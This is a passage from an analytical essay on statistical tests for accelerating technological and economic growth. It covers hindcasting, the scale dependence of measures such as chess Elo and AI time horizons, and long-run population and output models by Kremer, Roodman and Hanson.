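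In the temperature study, which uses 672 monthly values, even a gently bent curve had a BIC 30 to 84 points lower than a straight line in five datasets. The squared-term model scored a further 8 to 22 points lower. These margins would be large if the errors were independent, as the scores assume. A simulation in *Bitcoin's Power Law* (2026) shows how much this assumption can matter. On real daily prices, a curve made of three S-shaped components had an AIC 2,547 points lower than a simple power law. On data simulated from a power law with correlated noise, the same comparison wrongly favoured the three-component curve by 4,552 points.

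Even a sound comparison tests curves only over the dates in the data. Curves that nearly coincide over those dates can soon diverge, and a curve that fits well can soon fail, as von Foerster's hyperbola did. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's time horizons with a smaller squared error than METR's own exponential. The S-curve implies that the horizons will soon level off, while the exponential keeps climbing. The paper acknowledges that the comparison is less than rigorous because its curve has more parameters. It also argues that the forecast depends on whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning models arrives, and that can't be predicted by fitting a curve to past horizons.

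### Forecasting the past from earlier data

A better check on a growth model is a *hindcast*, in which the analyst makes a forecast using only the data up to some past date and compares it with what happened next. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this thousands of times for the costs of technologies ranging from transistors to beer. They started with 66 series and kept the 53 in which costs fell by a statistically significant amount.

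Farmer and Lafond model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed average amount plus a random shock, and the shock stays in all later costs. In the usual straight-line regression, a shock in one year has no effect on the next. For each possible starting year, they averaged the five most recent yearly changes and extended that average into the future. This produced 8,212 forecasts from the 53 series, 6,391 of them for 20 years ahead or less.

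If the shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of K, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes, is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from new shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the second from misjudging the average rate. Ten years ahead, the typical error is 5.5 times K if the rate is estimated from five past changes and 3.6 times K if it is estimated from 33. The actual squared errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond could match them by assuming that 63% of each shock carries over into the following year's change. But estimates from the individual series averaged only about 25%, and most series were too short to show whether the model is fully right.

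Two of Farmer and Lafond's results bear on whether growth rates are constant. Forecasts improved as the window of past data lengthened from 4 to 16 years. If growth rates drifted a lot, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, whereas general acceleration would have made it faster. These results are evidence against strong acceleration over one or two decades, but much weaker evidence about longer periods, because the series typically had only 15 or 20 points. Farmer and Lafond note that studies of computing over longer spans suggest acceleration.

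The main alternative to extrapolation in time is Wright's law, under which each doubling of cumulative production lowers cost by the same percentage. In the hindcasts of *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), it did only slightly better than extrapolation in time. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) explains that production has usually grown roughly exponentially too, which makes the two methods equivalent. If production growth sped up, costs would fall at an accelerating rate under Wright's law, even though producers learned no more from each doubling than before. An upward bend in performance per dollar could therefore come from faster-growing demand, with no change in how much technology helps research.

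### How much data the test needs

Suppose the log growth rate of a technology rises steadily from 0.30 to 0.40 a year over ten years (from 35% to 49% a year). The logarithm of its performance, starting from zero, is 0.30t + 0.005t² after t years and reaches 3.5 at the end. A technology with a constant log growth rate of 0.35 reaches the same level. Although the first technology's growth rate rises by a third, the gap between the two, 0.05t − 0.005t², is at most 0.125 log units, or about 13%, after five years.

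If the log growth rate rises by 0.01 a year for forty years, from 0.30 to 0.70, the largest gap between the log curve and a straight line joining its endpoints is 2 log units, a factor of about 7. The gap grows with the square of the time, so a period four times as long gives a gap sixteen times as large.

If the only errors are independent measurement errors of about 10%, eleven yearly readings over the decade estimate the bend with a standard error about two-thirds the size of the bend, so the result would usually be inconclusive. Over forty years, the standard error is only about a fortieth of the bend, which would make the bend easy to detect.

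Real series also contain shocks that accumulate. Farmer and Lafond's estimates of K, which combine these shocks with measurement error, range from 0.02 for milk in the United States to 0.83 for DNA sequencing. Technologies that improve faster tend to be noisier. K was 0.29 for laser diodes, whose cost fell at a log rate of 0.36 a year, and 0.15 for solar panels. The next table compares the bend from acceleration with the typical bend from random shocks alone, both in log units. The typical bend is the standard deviation of the gap at the midpoint when growth is steady and the yearly shocks are independent.

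| Length of series | Log growth rate at the end | Largest gap from acceleration | Typical gap from shocks, K = 0.15 | Typical gap from shocks, K = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.40 | 0.125 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 20 years | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| 40 years | 0.70 | 2.00 | 0.47 | 0.92 |

Over ten years, the shocks typically bend the line two to four times as much as the acceleration does. A ten-year series that looks straight is therefore almost no evidence that the growth rate was constant. With noise like that of laser diodes, a series would have to run for about 35 years to have an even chance of giving an estimate of the acceleration at least two standard errors above zero, and longer if the shocks carry over from year to year. Pooling series helps if their shocks are independent. Fifty ten-year series with this noise and the same acceleration would together give an estimate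 about 2.2 standard errors above zero, on average.

### How the choice of data can mislead

The start date of a series can make steady growth seem to accelerate. For example, a technology might grow at a log rate of 0.30 for decades, apart from five years of stagnation. If the series begins with the stagnation, the growth rate seems to rise from zero to 0.30, but if it begins just afterwards, the rate is constant. Short series such as METR's are especially sensitive to the start date.

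The choice of start date can also hide acceleration. Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, compared an exponential with a hyperbolic curve. The two fitted about equally well from 1850 to 1954, and again from 1959 to 2009, so neither period alone gave a reason to reject exponential growth. But the fitted growth rate rose from 0.66% a year in the first period to 1.6% in the second. Over the whole span, the hyperbolic curve fitted better. Hüsler and Sornette call it the clear winner, which seems too strong, since its squared error was only 12% smaller and it had an extra parameter. The older data also come from ice cores and the newer data from air samples. Their other check is a more useful model for studying technology. They re-estimated the curve's exponent for many combinations of start and end dates, which shows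 how much the answer depends on the window.

Many long series of technological performance, including those of Nagy and colleagues, contain only records, meaning values better than any before. This avoids having to track every machine, but the best of many machines beats the average by more than the best of a few does. If machines made in the same year differ by a standard deviation of 0.3 log units, the best of a hundred is on average about twice as good as a typical one. Suppose a historian finds one machine a year for the first half of a series and a hundred a year by the end. The record then gains an extra factor of two in the second half, even if the typical machine improves no faster. Records also never fall, so one overestimate can hide real progress until a later machine beats it.

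People also tend to study technologies because they are doing well now. Suppose fifty technologies all grow by 10% a year on average, but the rate for each decade varies independently with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The fastest of them in the latest decade will have grown by about 17% a year, compared with about 10% in the decade before. It will seem to have accelerated, as would several others in a book about the most exciting technologies.

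Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 series that showed no significant improvement, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They chose which series to drop using all the years of data, including those the hindcasts were supposed to predict. A technology that improved for a decade and then got worse might therefore have been left out of the test, which probably makes steady progress look more reliable than it was.

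### When the total accelerates and no part does

The growth rate of a total can rise even if each of its parts grows at a constant rate. In the next table, a large sector grows by 5% a year and a small one by 40%.

| Year | Slow sector | Fast sector | Total | Growth of the total in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 100 | 5.4% |
| 10 | 161 | 29 | 190 | 10.3% |
| 20 | 263 | 837 | 1,099 | 31.6% |
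| 30 | 428 | 24,201 | 24,629 | 39.4% |

The growth rate of the total is the average of the two sectors' rates, weighted by size. It rises as the fast sector's share grows, most quickly when the sectors are about equal in size. Eventually, the total settles into exponential growth at 40%. Every test described above would correctly detect acceleration in this series, even though neither sector has sped up or helped the other.

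The carbon dioxide figures are a simple case of this effect. Hüsler and Sornette's exponential model is a constant plus an exponential term, and their growth rates apply only to the exponential term. If the constant is positive, the growth rate of the total rises towards that of the exponential term, even though the term's own rate is constant.

Growth can also accelerate because its parts speed each other up. In a model that Hüsler and Sornette adapt from Kremer, population grows exponentially if technology is held constant, and technology can grow exponentially or more slowly if population is held constant. When each speeds up the other, both accelerate and reach a singularity on the same date. Plotting the logarithm of each part separately can distinguish this feedback from a mixture of parts growing at constant rates, because the lines bend upward under feedback but stay straight in a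 mixture. An upward bend in the parts does not prove feedback, since research inputs may also have sped up. But if only the total bends upward, the bend is poor evidence for the second premise.

### What a finite series cannot settle

Even when the parts do accelerate, the data don't establish how the growth will continue. A Box-Cox fit estimates r = 1 − λ only over the range of the data. Economists call r an *elasticity*, here the percentage by which the speed of progress rises when technology improves by 1%. Ord counts an elasticity above one as limited evidence for a coming singularity and an elasticity below one as limited evidence against it.

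For example, suppose dA/dt = 0.3A^1.1 and A starts at 1. The curve reaches a singularity after 33 years. Now suppose a second technology follows the same equation until A reaches 1,000, which takes almost 17 years, and then keeps the growth rate it has at that point. It never reaches a singularity, yet perfect measurements of the two would be identical for those 17 years. Conversely, a technology that has grown exponentially so far may later enter a range where the elasticity stays above one.

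This is why Ord argues that measurements over a finite period cannot confirm or rule out a later singularity. He suggests also looking at how the elasticity has changed over time, and at how far and how quickly the generation time can shrink. He warns that tiny differences decide the outcome near the threshold, and that existing measurements of AI ability are too rough to detect them.

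## How the choice of measure changes the answer

A test for acceleration checks whether the logarithm of a series bends upward, so its result depends on which series the analyst picks. One technology often has several reasonable measures, and the same history can be linear in one and exponential in another.

The computer scientist Ed Felten discusses the well-known case of computer chess in *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), a post for Princeton University's technology-policy centre, CITP. Chess players measure skill by Elo rating. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64% against them, counting a draw as half a win. In an earlier CITP post, Felten showed that the ratings of chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing capacity and algorithm performance grew exponentially. He concluded that exponential growth in the inputs had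 brought only linear growth in skill.

Some readers objected that linear growth in Elo is really exponential growth in quality. Felten accepted that both descriptions are mathematically valid, since Elo is the logarithm of strength. The ratio of two players' strengths is the expected ratio of their scores against each other, and every 400 Elo points multiply strength by ten. Programs gained about 50 Elo points a year, so their strength grew by about 33% a year and doubled every 2.4 years. The next table follows an imaginary program that improves at exactly this pace.

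| Year | Elo rating | Strength (year 0 = 1) | Share of points against a player rated 2,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,900 | 1 | 0.3% |
| 10 | 2,400 | 18 | 5% |
| 20 | 2,900 | 316 | 50% |
| 30 | 3,400 | 5,623 | 95% |

All three columns describe the same games, but the rating follows a straight line, the strength follows an exponential curve, and the share of points follows an S-curve. Raising 2 to the power of the strength would give an accelerating series, though its unit would have no meaning for chess players.

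Felten preferred Elo because the U.S. Chess Federation divides players into classes that are each 200 points wide. Those classes are a convenient way to group human players, so they are weak evidence that 200 points represent the same amount of progress at every level. Ord thinks it is unclear whether linear or exponential growth is the better description.

### Which conclusions survive a change of scale

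Whether a technology is accelerating depends on the scale, because taking logarithms turns double exponential growth into exponential growth. A finite-time singularity is harder to remove by changing the scale. Ord calls two measures *similar* if each grows without bound whenever the other does. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, so if either becomes infinite, the other does so on the same date.

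For example, the hyperbola 20/(20 − t) starts at 1 and becomes infinite after 20 years. It reaches 2 after 10 years, 20 after 19 years and 200 after 19.9 years. Its base-2 logarithm, which counts the doublings, is 1, 4.3 and 7.6 at those times. The logarithm grows far more slowly, but it also becomes infinite at year 20.

A finite series cannot establish a singularity, so an analyst has to work with the conclusion that growth rates have risen, which, unlike a singularity, depends on the scale. This first premise of a subcritical explosion is therefore incomplete until the analyst specifies which quantity grew.

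The feedback gain avoids this problem because it compares two small improvements in the same quantity, and changing the scale changes both in the same proportion.

Ord's rule also has an exception, because a measure with no upper limit may correspond to one that has a limit. Engineers often describe a machine by its *mean time between failures*. Suppose an AI system makes mistakes in 10% of its tasks, and this error rate falls by two percentage points a year.

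| Year | Share of tasks done correctly | Average number of tasks per failure | Growth of that number in the following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 | 25% |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 94% | 16.7 | 50% |
| 3 | 96% | 25 | 100% |
| 4 | 98% | 50 | no finite value |
| 5 | 100% | infinite | – |

The number of tasks per failure follows a perfect hyperbola and reaches a singularity in year 5. In that year, the system simply stops making mistakes on these tasks. Ord borrows the physicists' term *coordinate singularity* for an infinity that comes from the choice of measure. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole had one at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it was an artefact of his coordinates.

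### What an infinite time horizon would mean

METR's time horizon behaves in a similar way. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks and then had AI models attempt the same tasks. They fitted each model's success rate with the equation

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the typical time taken by people who completed the task, β sets how quickly success falls off with task length, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-curve from 0 to 1. The time horizon h is the task length at which p is one half. If a model succeeded at tasks of every length, no finite h would fit. Kwa and colleagues accept that a future general AI "could technically have an infinite time horizon".

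Ord argues that such a model would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test but might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning. Another system might solve much harder problems with much less computation. The horizon also measures the length of tasks rather than the speed of work, so an infinite horizon would not shrink the generation time of AI research to zero.

Long before that point, it is unclear whether each doubling of the horizon is an equal gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks was for 26 AI models and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose at all. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going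 from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If ability improved steadily, the horizon would grow faster as models passed through the 2 to 30 minute range and more slowly afterwards. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth was exponential over the whole period.

A larger doubt is whether the horizon or its logarithm better matches what people mean by ability. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, notes that METR estimated a horizon of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If ability were proportional to the horizon, one version update would have added more ability than all earlier AI progress. Lewis suggests that the exponential may instead come from people, because the time a person needs for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty. On that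 view, exponential growth in horizons is roughly linear growth in ability. This is plausible, but the horizon may still be the right measure for some purposes. Employers pay for hours of work, and hours may matter more to them than difficulty.

Human times depend on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues in its code. Multiplying every time by the same factor changes the horizon but not its growth rate, while an error that varies with task length does change the growth rate. On another set of coding tasks, where the human times were estimated, the horizon doubled in about 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks. This may be partly because the estimates were especially low for the easiest tasks, which made the weaker models' horizons too short.

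### Ceilings and combined indices

AI researchers usually test models on *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks scored as a percentage. The score cannot exceed 100%, so it has to flatten eventually, even if the models are improving faster than ever. It also stays near zero while every task is too hard, which hides early progress. A score at either extreme rarely means complete mastery or complete inability.

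A combined index tries to avoid these limits by linking easy benchmarks to hard ones through models that took both. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built one from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method. They assumed that

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is larger when the benchmark separates models within a narrower range. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores. No model can exhaust the scale as long as people keep adding harder benchmarks.

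The zero and the unit of this scale are arbitrary. GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, a 66% increase, but adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would fit the data equally well and reduce the increase to 1%. A percentage growth rate of such an index is therefore meaningless. An analyst can still test whether the index gains more points each year than before by checking whether the index itself, rather than its logarithm, curves upward.

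Ho and colleagues also found that, for models with both measures, the time horizon was roughly exp(3.69C − 4.58), where C is the model's score on the index. Each gain of 0.19 in C doubles the horizon, so when the index rises linearly, the horizon grows exponentially. The same progress can therefore look steady on a chart of the index and explosive on a chart of horizons.

The size of one index point depends on the S-curve that Ho and colleagues assumed. With their curve, a rise from 88% to 98% on a benchmark counts for almost five times as much as a rise from 50% to 60%. With a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the two would count equally, and Lewis points out that the straight line fits the data about as well. He thinks the choice makes little difference to the broad trend. He worries more that benchmarks and models change together. If newer benchmarks separate models within a narrower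 range of ability, a small real gain produces a large rise in scores. The calculation can correct for this through α, but only if the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark, which Lewis doubts.

A combined index also reduces ability to one number. The *ADELE technical blog* on AI evaluation lists earlier analyses that variously found one, two or three separate abilities behind models' scores. If laboratories start to favour one ability and new benchmarks test it more heavily, the index can rise faster even if overall progress does not.

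### Inputs, efficiency, capability and effects

Writers on accelerating technology have had different quantities in mind. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) lists intelligence, computations per second per dollar, economic growth, total output and the density of energy flow. Most measures of technology fall into four kinds, each with a different use in an argument about feedback.

| Kind | Examples | Use in the argument |
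|---|---|---|
| Inputs | research spending, researchers, chips bought | show whether extra effort could explain faster progress |
| Efficiency | price-performance, computation needed for a given result | show how much more a given input achieves |
| Capability | tasks done, time horizon, chess strength | show what the technology can do |
| Effects | economic output, welfare | show what people gain from using it |

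These measures can give different answers for the same technology. Suppose that spending on computation grows by 40% a year and price-performance by 30%. The amount of computation that people buy grows by 82% a year. If spending growth rises to 80%, growth in computation accelerates to 134% a year, even though chips are improving no faster. If capability depends on the logarithm of computation, as it roughly seemed to in Felten's chess example, capability would rise by a constant amount each year before the change and by a larger constant amount each year after it.

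The claim of a subcritical explosion is about efficiency and capability, the two kinds of measure that can stand for A, the level of technology in Jones's equation. Research must improve the measured quantity, and that quantity must in turn help research. Measures of inputs are still needed to test the second premise, that feedback caused the rise. The same series can be a different kind of measure in different feedback loops. Chips, for instance, are an input to AI research but the output of the chip industry.

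Recent models of AI that improves AI often use efficiency for A because this avoids having to define intelligence. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion" and warns that even unlimited computation might not make today's AI methods good at tasks whose results no one can check automatically. Measuring efficiency also requires measuring capability, since a cheaper model is more efficient only if it is as good. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) builds a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, using one capability number per model estimated from many benchmarks. Errors in that number affect the index, but the arbitrary choice of its zero and unit does not.

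Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress, because people already know why they care about them. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly recommends data on usage and economic impact, though these lag and are harder to collect. Such measures are good for judging how much AI matters but less useful for detecting feedback in research, because output can rise for years as firms adopt a technology that has stopped improving. Models of the whole economy are an exception, because population and output are part of the feedback loop in them.

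### What a usable measure needs

A measure that can test for a subcritical explosion should meet four conditions:

- *Its unit has a meaning outside the test.* A dollar or an hour of skilled work does, but an index point does not. The meaning also has to carry over to other tasks. As Nguyen and Fithian report, METR found that human time was only weakly related to AI success in understanding videos.
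- *Its definition stays the same over time.* The best chess programs now draw so often that tournaments start them from unbalanced positions, according to Lewis. A rating earned that way measures something slightly different from an older rating.
- *It has no ceiling within the period.* Felten cites an estimate that perfect play would rate about 3,600, only about 100 points above the best program of 2018. The longest available task can limit a time horizon in the same way.
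- *It has a known link to research speed.* In the research equation, this link is the exponent s, which measures how much technology helps researchers.

Price-performance comes closest to meeting the first three conditions, although calculations on old and new machines are not always comparable. It meets the fourth only where computation limits research. Chess strength clearly fails the fourth, because a program can become thousands of times stronger without noticeably helping anyone design its successor, so s is close to zero on any scale. For general AI models, s could be much larger, but estimating it requires evidence on how much faster researchers work when they use the models, which benchmark scores and time horizons do not provide.

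## Population and world output over the long run

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They fitted the estimates with the curve

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%. It reaches infinity at t = 2026.87, or Friday, 13 November 2026, with a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. Because the exponent is almost 1, the growth rate is roughly one divided by the number of years left, so it is 1% a year with a century to go and 2% with fifty years to go.

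In October 2026, five weeks before the date, the world has a little over 8 billion people. The curve gives 205 billion for the start of 2026. The next table shows when actual population diverged from the curve, using figures going back to one million BC from Kremer (1993), *Population Growth and Technological Change*.

| Decade | Actual growth rate | Growth rate on the 1960 curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1930s | 1.08% a year | 1.08% a year |
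| 1940s | 1.28% | 1.21% |
| 1950s | 1.82% | 1.38% |
| 1960s | 2.02% | 1.60% |
| 1970s | 1.86% | 1.91% |
| 1980s | 1.81% | 2.38% |

Population grew faster than the curve for two decades after the war. Its growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year around 1970 and has since fallen to a little under 1%, while the curve kept steepening. Because of its earlier lead, population was still above the curve in 1987, when Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that it was still ahead in 1994. When the world reached 6 billion people in October 1999, the curve stood at 6.8 billion. Someone who watched only the number of people would have noticed the curve's failure about twenty years after the growth rate began to fall.

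### Kremer's model

Kremer explained why growth might rise with population in the first place. An invention costs the same to make however many people end up using it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, a larger population makes more inventions, and everyone can use them. The model has four steps:

1. People produce output on a fixed amount of land. With technology A and population p, output is A·p^α, where α is below 1. Output per person is A·p^(α−1), which falls as more people share the land.
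2. Population grows when income per person is above some fixed level and shrinks when it is below. It therefore settles where income equals that level, which makes p proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). At α = ⅔, doubling technology supports eight times as many people, and they are no richer than before.
3. Technology grows at the rate cp, where c is research productivity per person.
4. Population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology, so its growth rate is cp/(1−α).

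Doubling the population doubles the growth rate. This is the power-law equation with r = 2, and its solution is a hyperbola much like von Foerster's.

The result can hold even if ideas get harder to find. Kremer shows that if each invention adds a fixed absolute amount to technology (β = 1 in Jones's equation), population growth still rises with population, in proportion to p^⅔. This is because the feedback gain is 3, far above the threshold. A 1% improvement in technology feeds 3% more people, and 3% more people eventually make technology 3% better.

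Kremer also chose values, λ = 1.2 and β = 0.6, that match both ancient population growth and modern productivity growth of 2% a year. These values give the whole loop a gain of 6. If population stops responding to technology, the loop no longer exists, and technology grows twice as fast as population.

Kremer considers and rejects the possibility that technology drove its own acceleration without needing more people. To reproduce the population record with no contribution from extra inventors, the speed of technological progress would have to rise with roughly the fourth power of the level of technology. The doubling of technology after the Second World War would then have made its growth rate eight times as high. But growth in income per person rose from about 0.5% to 2% a year during the nineteenth century and certainly did not exceed 3.5% in the twentieth.

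This is useful evidence for the third premise of a subcritical explosion, that the gain is below one. With a fixed number of people, technology runs away only if that power is above 1. A power of 4 is clearly wrong, but a power of 1.1 would be much harder to exclude on this evidence alone, because doubling technology would raise its growth rate by only 7%.

### Testing it on a million years of population

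Kremer took 37 dates from one million BC to 1980 and compared the population at each date with its average growth rate until the next. Each additional billion people was associated with an increase of 0.52 percentage points in annual growth, with a standard error of 0.03. The fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as the model predicts. When Kremer instead let the growth rate depend on a power of population, the estimated exponent was 1.03, or 1.22 if the data stopped in 1960.

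The straight-line fit to growth rates looks very good, but it mostly reflects the last few centuries, when the rates were large. The next table groups Kremer's figures into longer periods. The last column gives the growth rates that the fitted line predicts for the populations at the start and end of each period.

| Period | Population (millions) | Actual growth rate | On Kremer's line |
|---|---|---|---|
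| 1,000,000–10,000 BC | 0.125 to 4 | 0.0004% a year | 0.0001% to 0.002% a year |
| 10,000–1000 BC | 4 to 50 | 0.03% | 0.002% to 0.03% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 to 170 | 0.12% | 0.03% to 0.09% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 to 265 | 0.04% | 0.09% to 0.14% |
| 1000–1600 | 265 to 545 | 0.12% | 0.14% to 0.29% |
| 1600–1800 | 545 to 900 | 0.25% | 0.29% to 0.47% |
| 1800–1900 | 900 to 1,625 | 0.59% | 0.47% to 0.85% |
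| 1900–1950 | 1,625 to 2,516 | 0.87% | 0.85% to 1.3% |
| 1950–1990 | 2,516 to 5,333 | 1.9% | 1.3% to 2.8% |

Growth clearly sped up over the whole span, but not steadily. Population grew no faster between 1000 and 1600 than in the last millennium BC, although there were several times as many people. Kremer attributes the weak stretches to disasters, including the Black Death, the Mongol conquests and the fall of the Ming dynasty. When he gives more weight to growth averaged over longer intervals, population is a significant predictor of growth in every sample that extends past 4000 BC. That seems enough to show a long-run trend, but not that growth followed population closely before about 1600.

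Kremer's second test compares separate regions instead of relying on the shape of the curve. When the ice melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas separated several groups of people who had similar technology. If more people produce more ideas, technology should have advanced fastest in the largest region.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 |
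| Americas | 38 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

In 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities and farming, which mainland Australia mostly lacked, and Tasmania lacked even the boomerang and the bone needle. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which is smaller still, died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. Kremer puts the chance at 1 in 24 that the four inhabited regions would fall in this order by luck.

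The ranking supports an effect of population on technology, which a curve through world totals cannot do by itself, but it is much weaker evidence about the size of the effect. The model matches the density of the Old World only if research responds about six times as strongly to population as in the first test, and it then predicts just a sixth of the density in the Americas. The four regions also differed in many ways besides size, including the quality of their land and the number of plants and animals suited to farming.

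### One curve or a series of jumps

Johansen and Sornette revisited the hyperbola using United Nations population figures up to 1998, an estimate of world output and six stock-market indices. A plain power law fitted to population put the singularity in 2078. They then added a wave that speeds up as the singularity approaches, which cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size and moved the date to 2056. After refitting the curve to shortened versions of the series, they settled on 2052, give or take ten years.

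That margin looks too narrow, because the wave adds three parameters to a short series, a second solution with the wave gave 2079, and the version that stopped in 1970 gave significantly different results. Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had already slowed, and they compare the slowdown to a spinning coin, which turns ever faster until friction stops it just before the mathematical singularity. On this reading, the peak around 1970 marks the start of a transition. But a theory is very hard to test if both acceleration and slowdown count as signs of an approaching singularity.

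Hanson (2000) offers a rival account that treats the hunting, farming and industrial eras as separate exponential modes. It estimates that the doubling time of output was 224,000 years for hunting and 909 years for farming, and is 6.3 years for industry, though the world economy has not yet fully reached the industrial rate. Hanson suggests that if another mode follows the same pattern, its doubling time will be measured in days, but two past transitions are weak evidence for such a forecast.

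Kremer's population figures make this reading attractive. Population doubled about every 200,000 years before 10,000 BC and about every 1,000 years from 5000 BC to AD 1500. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019.

Roodman fitted a single accelerating process with random shocks to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In simplified form,

growth rate = sY^B + δ + random shock

where Y is output, s sets the strength of reinvestment and δ allows for decay. B is the feature that matters here. At zero, growth does not depend on the size of the economy. Roodman estimates it at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so doubling output raises the first term by 46%. The shocks matter because an epidemic or a lucky invention can shift all later growth, and a model that treats them as simple measurement error understates how widely history could have varied. Most of the actual observations fall between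 the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions.

The estimated dates are less stable than that good fit suggests. Starting the data a million years ago and using yearly figures after 1950 moves the median explosion date from 2047 to 2060. Fitting population alone gives 2175. When Roodman fits income per person instead, the median simulation explodes by 6600 BC, so the model fails for that series. Ending the output data in 2000 gives a median of 2031, so nineteen more years of data made the estimate sixteen years later.

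Roodman tested his model by refitting it at each date using only earlier data and comparing its prediction with what happened. Growth was higher than predicted during the first century of the industrial revolution and has been lower than predicted since 1960. A smooth curve with the same B and an explosion in 2047 implies growth of 6.5% a year in 2019 and 8.7% by 2026, but actual growth has been about 3%. Under Hanson's account, we would expect a jump followed by a long stretch of steady growth, so the last two centuries somewhat favour his account, although the single curve describes the whole period more simply.

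### How much of the record is reconstruction

Roodman's series for world output multiplies estimated population by estimated income per person, since no one measured output in periods such as 5000 BC. For 10,000 BC and earlier, he assumes a subsistence income of $400 a year. For the years 1, 1000 and 1500, he uses the economist Angus Maddison's estimates, which are between $450 and $570. Between these dates, he assumes that income per person moved in proportion to population on a logarithmic scale. This makes income fall slightly after the Black Death, although historians think survivors in Europe grew richer.

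From 10,000 BC to 1500, estimated population rose about a hundredfold and estimated income per person rose by about 40%. Nearly all the growth in output over that period therefore came from population growth, so output before 1500 should not count as evidence of accelerating growth independent of the population estimates.

An earlier series, by DeLong (1998), relies even more on assumptions. Population growth and income rose together between the early nineteenth century and about 1950, and DeLong uses that relationship to infer income in far earlier periods from population growth. Roodman doubts that a relationship from an era when people were escaping subsistence also held while they were living at it. Hanson used DeLong's preferred series, with changes to the earliest population figures.

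Different authors' estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but these authors have often copied or adjusted one another's numbers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Population figures for years before 200 BC come from archaeology and anthropology, since few usable censuses exist.

Kremer gives two good replies. First, random errors would tend to hide the effect he is looking for, which is growth rising with population. If a historian's figure for one date is too low, growth up to the next date looks too fast, so low population seems to go with high growth. Second, the historians behind his main series thought in terms of sudden technological revolutions followed by plateaus, so they had no reason to make their estimates fit a hyperbola. Three other population series also show the effect.

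Roodman tested how much errors in the output figures would matter by multiplying or dividing the oldest ones by about 2.7, with smaller changes for later dates. The median predicted year of the explosion moved only to 2050 or 2043. With data up to 2000, switching to DeLong's series moved the median from 2031 to 2022.

These checks resolve the concern that ancient figures are all too high or all too low. They are much less useful for settling whether growth rose smoothly or in jumps, because that depends on the pattern between dates, where the estimates rely most on interpolation. Either way, growth clearly accelerated. At 2% a year, 170 million people would become 5 billion in about 170 years, so population can't have grown at anything like its twentieth-century rate for most of the last two thousand years.

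### Why growth stopped accelerating

Kremer's simple model assumes that any extra income immediately turns into extra people. His fuller model assumes that population takes time to respond to income and that, above a certain income level, richer people have fewer children. As technology improves faster, population eventually cannot keep pace, so income per person rises. Once income passes that level, population growth falls. Kremer cites several possible reasons, including longer education and higher wages, which mean that parents give up more income when they spend time raising children.

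According to Roodman, the average number of births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. The positive effect of technology on population, which had given the feedback loop between the two a gain far above one, weakened and then reversed in rich countries.

*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, an essay by one of Roodman's colleagues, argues that if new ideas become harder to find, exponential population growth supports exponential growth in technology. Growth accelerates when more output also produces more people. On this view, the same theory explains both the long acceleration and why growth has not accelerated further since about 1880. Davidson (2021) makes a similar argument in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* and notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for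 150 years.

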